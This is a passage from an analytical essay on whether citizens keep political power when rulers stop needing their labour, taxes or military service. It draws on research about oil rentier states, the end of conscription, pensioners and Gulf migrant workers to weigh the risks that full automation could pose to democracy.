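Neither motive requires the new voters to be useful as workers or soldiers. A party that expects to lose the next election could still want to enlarge the electorate in a country where machines did all the work. But party rivalry helps people only where elections already decide who governs, and a rich family that lives far from everyone else has less reason to pay for other people's drains.

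The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that most rulers chose democracy. For *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), he examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that deliberate choices, including bargains to prevent a revolution or motivate soldiers, could explain at most about a third. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered. They called elections they lost, started wars they could not win, ignored unrest until it overthrew them, began reforms that got out of control, or picked a successor who turned out to be a democrat.

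This seriously challenges any theory in which elites calculate what they need from their people, but the people still matter. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator, held a referendum on whether he should stay in power for another eight years. He expected to win but got 44 per cent of the vote. He then asked the other members of the junta for emergency powers, and they refused. The head of the air force had already told reporters that Pinochet had lost. The mistake ended his rule because he needed other commanders and their men to overturn the result. A dictator whose forces were machines that answered only to him could lose such a vote and still stay in office.

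## What happens when rulers do not need their people's labour or service

Some rulers have had so much oil money that they hardly needed their subjects' work or taxes. Many rich democracies have stopped drafting young men, and they support tens of millions of pensioners who no longer work. No dictator has yet had an army of machines, and none of these cases is close to full automation. But in each, a large group has lost part of the usefulness that, according to the threshold claim, keeps people politically included.

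### How oil money replaces taxpayers

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, not on taxing its people's work. Economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what it takes to keep something in production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Pumping oil takes few workers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's well-known definition of a rentier state, in which only a few people generate the wealth and the rest distribute or spend it. An automated economy could fit that description, which is why Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the supposed curse of oil.

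Ross describes several ways oil money might keep a ruler in power. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask what it does with their money. It can buy off possible opponents with jobs and contracts, and use its wealth to stop independent businesses and associations from forming. It can also spend more on soldiers and police. In that case people may want democracy as much as anyone else, but they face a better-armed government.

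In *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness* (2013), the political scientist David Wiens treats the relationship between a government and its citizens as a bargain, in which citizens can threaten to withhold taxes, votes or military service. Oil money reduces the government's need for their taxes and can also make their threats less credible. Wiens argues that either change is enough to make a government ignore its citizens. Suppose a government spends 100 a year and raises 80 of it from taxes. If half the taxpayers refuse to pay, it loses 40 and may be unable to pay its army. If it gets 90 from oil and 10 from taxes, the same refusal loses it only 5.

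The process may also work in reverse. Jordan's economy relied on foreign aid and on money that Jordanians working abroad sent home. Both fell in the 1980s, and a study that Ross cites found that pressure for political representation then grew. In 1989 Jordan held its first general election in 22 years. But Saudi Arabia introduced a value added tax in 2018, tripled it in 2020 and has still held no national elections. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

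### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He checked whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted how democratic its government was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria would lower a country's score by 1.5 points, and that equal reliance on other minerals would lower it by 2.1.

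Exports of food and other crops did not do the same harm. This fits the threshold claim, because farming needs many more workers than oil. But income from crops usually goes to private growers and traders, so Ross's result cannot separate the effect of needing more workers from the effect of the government receiving less money.

El Salvador, a coffee exporter, is an example of how a need for workers may not protect them. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, describe the country's presidential election of February 1977, held after coffee prices had risen by an average of 41 per cent a year for three years. The ruling party's candidate won by fraud, and government forces attacked a protest rally, killing as many as fifty people. In November the government removed almost all legal limits on violence against civilians. Growers' need for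 large numbers of pickers to bring in the harvest did not restrain the government.

Ross also tested how oil might weaken democracy. When he added taxes to his calculation, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent, so low taxes may explain about a sixth of it. However, the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he looked two or three years after a change in taxes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that paying taxes gives people a lasting habit of demanding a voice. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce. Their rulers had apparently bought better equipment or paid their troops more, which is roughly what rulers with machines would do on a larger scale if the threshold claim is right.

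Ross's study mostly compares different countries, which is a weakness because Kuwait, for example, differs from Denmark in much besides oil. When he compared each country with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo investigated this doubt in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources, using data from as far back as 1800. As resource income grew, democracy declined in 8 of these countries, rose in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries up to 2006, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

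Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that a study of resource-rich countries alone has no control group. Many oil producers became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratised much further and faster, so oil could still have slowed the producers down.

They also argue that most of those two centuries say little about oil. No country produced even $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars, until 1918. Foreign companies then kept much of the profit until governments renegotiated their contracts or seized their assets. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. If oil helps dictators by making them rich, its effect should appear only after that change. The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy fits this expectation:

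| | Less than $100 of oil per person | At least $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

After 1980, dictatorships that produced more than $500 per person had a 0.74 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year, compared with 3.51 per cent for all others. If those rates had held steady for the 22 years, the chance over the whole period would have been about 15 per cent for a major producer and 54 per cent for other dictatorships.

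Andersen and Ross found the same break around 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time, which answers the main objection to Ross's earlier study. Oil money seems to help dictators survive, but they estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984. They also admit they cannot prove that the transfer of oil profits to governments caused the break.

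The timing suggests that the danger from automation depends on who receives the income. If private companies owned the machines, a government would still have to get money from them, as oil-producing governments once had to bargain with foreign companies. The companies would have leverage over the government even if nobody else did.

### Oil in established democracies

The threshold claim is mainly a warning to countries that are already democratic, so it matters whether oil undermines existing democracies or only stops new ones from forming. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark tested these two effects separately in 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. They found that greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, and that this effect grew over the years. Resource dependence had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived,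 although some earlier studies had found one.

They explain the difference by the order of events. In Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States, voters could already dismiss their leaders and monitor government spending before large oil revenues arrived. Oil money gives a dictator the means to prevent such controls from developing.

Wiens and colleagues classify every country as either a democracy or a dictatorship, so they could miss a government that weakened the courts and press but kept holding real elections. Caselli and Tesei's study is less prone to this problem because it rates political systems on a scale from −10 to +10. They measured changes in the world price of each country's main export, which few governments can influence, and found that a sudden rise had no effect on democracies' political systems.

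Higher oil prices made some dictatorships harsher, however. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan introduced strict conditions for political parties in 2002, after the price of oil had doubled in three years. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight. In the most secure dictatorships, such as Saudi Arabia, higher prices changed almost nothing. Caselli and Tesei suggest that each extra sum a ruler spends on protecting himself achieves less than the one before.

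These findings are the best evidence that democracy can survive when a government receives a lot of money that its people did not earn. They fit the argument that institutions can outlast the need that produced them. But oil-rich democracies still taxed their people and depended on them as workers and soldiers.

Venezuela is a reason for caution even without automation. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy there. That democracy began in 1958 and broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Caselli and Tesei observe that the country's swings between democracy and autocracy have closely followed the price of oil. Oil can help a few democracies and damage a few others even if its average effect across all democracies is zero.

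### Norway, Kuwait and Nigeria

The three countries below all export a lot of oil but have treated their people very differently. The first column is a rough calculation for the mid-2020s that assumes oil at $70 a barrel and excludes natural gas.

| | Yearly oil production per citizen | Political rights when oil production began | What citizens received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $8,000 | All adults could vote | Public services, and savings for later generations |
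| Kuwait | $40,000 | A ruling family governed | Government jobs and benefits, with limited political power |
| Nigeria | $170 | Britain still ruled | Little for most people, and decades of military rule |

Norway shows that a democracy can manage an oil windfall, but not that it can stay democratic when the state no longer needs its people. It gave all men the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, more than half a century before companies found oil off its coast. Its government puts its oil revenue into an investment fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. It taxes wages and purchases heavily and still conscripts some young people. By Ross's figures, fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of Norway's GDP in 1995, compared with 46 per cent of Kuwait's.

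Kuwait's rulers come closer to not needing their people's labour or service. Citizens pay no income tax, and most of those who work have government jobs, many of which the state created to share out its oil money. They also receive free health care and schooling and help with housing. Before oil, the ruling family depended on the merchants for revenue. Ross cites a study by Jill Crystal which found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants.

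Kuwait's emirs have been generous with money but less dependable about sharing power. One emir suspended the elected parliament in 1986. In exile after Iraq invaded in 1990, he needed his people's loyalty and foreign armies. He promised leading Kuwaitis that he would restore the parliament, and an election followed in 1992. The present emir faced no such emergency in 2024, when he suspended parliament again for up to four years. The government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. Kuwaitis can live well without working much, but they have no secure way to stop the ruler from ending the arrangement or excluding people from it.

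The emirs may also be generous partly because they fear unrest. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, or about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food. The government said the gift marked national anniversaries. If fear was part of the reason, a ruler with reliable robot police might give less.

Nigeria has more than 200 million people and too little oil to support them all. A ruler with $170 per person cannot make everyone comfortable, but he can make a few thousand officers and politicians rich. Soldiers governed the country for most of the years from 1966 to 1999. By Ross's estimates, new oil also does more damage in poorer countries. A country of 20 million people that found oil worth $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points on his scale if its income per person had been $800, and 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

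Despite its oil wealth, Nigeria has had elected civilian governments since 1999, and in 2015 a sitting president lost an election and left office. Ordinary workers also have some leverage. Oil paid for much of the government's budget in 2012, but the government could not govern cities that a strike had shut down. When it ended a petrol subsidy that January, a general strike lasted about a week and the government restored part of the subsidy.

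A highly automated country would probably produce far more per person than Kuwait does. If its government controlled that income, living standards would probably be closer to Kuwait's than to Nigeria's. People might be more likely to have political power afterwards if they had it before automation, as Norwegians did before oil.

### Migrant workers in the Gulf

About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work outside government. Unlike most citizens, they are essential to the economy, but they have no vote and little prospect of citizenship. Under the sponsorship system common in the Gulf, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer, so someone who complains about unpaid wages may lose both a job and a home.

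In 2008 thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over their pay. The government deported hundreds of them. It also set a minimum wage for cleaners, a small gain for those who stayed, but the strike won no political rights for anyone.

The cleaners were in a weak position because Kuwait needed their work but could get it from other people. If an employer can replace deported strikers within a month, it loses at most about a month of their work plus the cost of recruitment. A European government in 1914 could not have deported its miners and soldiers and recruited millions of new ones abroad. AI systems that can be copied could make other workers as easy to replace as the cleaners were.

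Kuwait seems to contradict the threshold claim, because citizens whose work matters little live far better than migrants whose work matters a great deal. A defender of the claim can reply that the emir needs citizens to staff the army and the ministries, and that a ruling family surrounded by a foreign majority wants a loyal population of its own. Machines could take over the army and ministry jobs. If they also replaced the migrants, the ruling family might no longer need citizens for their loyalty either.

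### What oil rulers still need

Even a rich rentier state depends on its oil workers. The shah of Iran had spent much of his country's oil wealth on his armed forces, but when the oil workers went on strike in late 1978, production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The strike, mass protests and wavering soldiers all helped to bring him down, and he fled in January 1979. Although the oil workers were a tiny share of the population, nobody could quickly replace them, whereas a fully automated oil industry would have kept producing without them.

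Rulers of oil states also need foreign customers. When prices collapse, they may have to cut benefits or raise taxes, as Saudi Arabia did. Many need foreign military protection too. Kuwait's army could not stop Iraq, and the ruling family returned only after a coalition led by the United States had driven the Iraqis out. Foreign customers and protectors can press a ruler to treat his people better, although they often care more about the oil.

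An automated state might produce its own goods and weapons and then need none of these groups, so people could lose more leverage than they have in oil states. But the danger to existing democracies may be smaller than oil states suggest, because most of the harsh examples come from countries where a small group already ruled when the oil money arrived.

### Democracies after conscription

The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, two years before it ended the draft, partly because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam who could not vote. Nobody seriously tried to raise the age again when the draft ended. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, when it no longer needed to conscript young people. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy since.

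Social spending did not fall either. In the United States it rose from about 13 per cent of GDP in 1980 to about 18 per cent in 2019. Some of that increase came from an ageing population and expensive health care, so the government did not necessarily become more generous to each person. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that the welfare state depended mainly on the need for recruits.

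Taxes on the rich fit that idea better. The top rate of federal income tax in the United States was 94 per cent at the end of the Second World War and 70 per cent when the draft ended. It had fallen to 28 per cent by 1988 and is now 37 per cent. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments imposed very high rates in the world wars because conscription made it seem fair that the rich should at least give up their money if the poor had to risk their lives. This case for high taxes lost its force when governments stopped conscripting people.

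Britain's timing fits this explanation less well. Its top tax rate on earnings was still 83 per cent in the late 1970s, almost twenty years after the last call-up, and fell to 40 per cent in 1988. Conservative governments in both countries wanted lower taxes for other reasons, including the belief that high rates discouraged work and investment. The end of conscription did not make the cuts inevitable, though it may have made them easier to defend.

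The vote has therefore outlasted the military need that helped produce it, but the young men who no longer had to fight still had to work and pay taxes. Income and payroll taxes, mostly on earnings from work, provide more than four-fifths of the American government's revenue.

### Pensioners

Pensioners have lost most of their leverage as workers, yet politicians in democracies are often afraid to offend them. From 2016 to 2020 the British government froze most benefits for people of working age while it raised the state pension by at least 2.5 per cent every year. In 2024 a new government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. It restored the payment for most of them the following year, after widespread anger and poor local election results.

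Older people also vote more. In the American presidential election of 2024, turnout was about 75 per cent among citizens over 65 and about 48 per cent among those aged 18 to 24. But votes are only part of the explanation, because pensioners still need allies to form a majority. If they are 20 per cent of adults and 75 per cent of them vote, while 60 per cent of everyone else does, they cast about 24 per cent of the votes.

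Many of pensioners' allies are workers. A cut in pensions would leave some people in their forties supporting their parents, and nearly every worker hopes to live long enough to draw a pension. Pensioners also paid taxes for decades, so other voters tend to think pensioners have earned their income. The long-term unemployed can vote too, but fewer workers expect to join them, and governments usually treat them less well than pensioners.

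In France in 2023, workers held months of strikes against a plan to raise their pension age from 62 to 64, but the plan became law. Parliament suspended it in late 2025, after a prime minister without a majority needed Socialist votes to stay in office. The suspension depended on votes in parliament, although the strikes had made the issue hard for politicians to ignore.

Pensioners are therefore evidence that people can keep political power without working, at least while others work. In a fully automated country, the payments would come from the owners of the machines, who would not be paying in the hope of receiving a pension later, as workers do today. But almost every voter would live on those payments, so the recipients could win elections without allies.

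Pensioners who can vote would still need someone to carry out the result. The officials who pay pensions today, and the police who would face the crowds if the payments stopped, mostly have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have a personal reason to respect that vote. If machines did those jobs, pensioners could still vote but would lose that protection.
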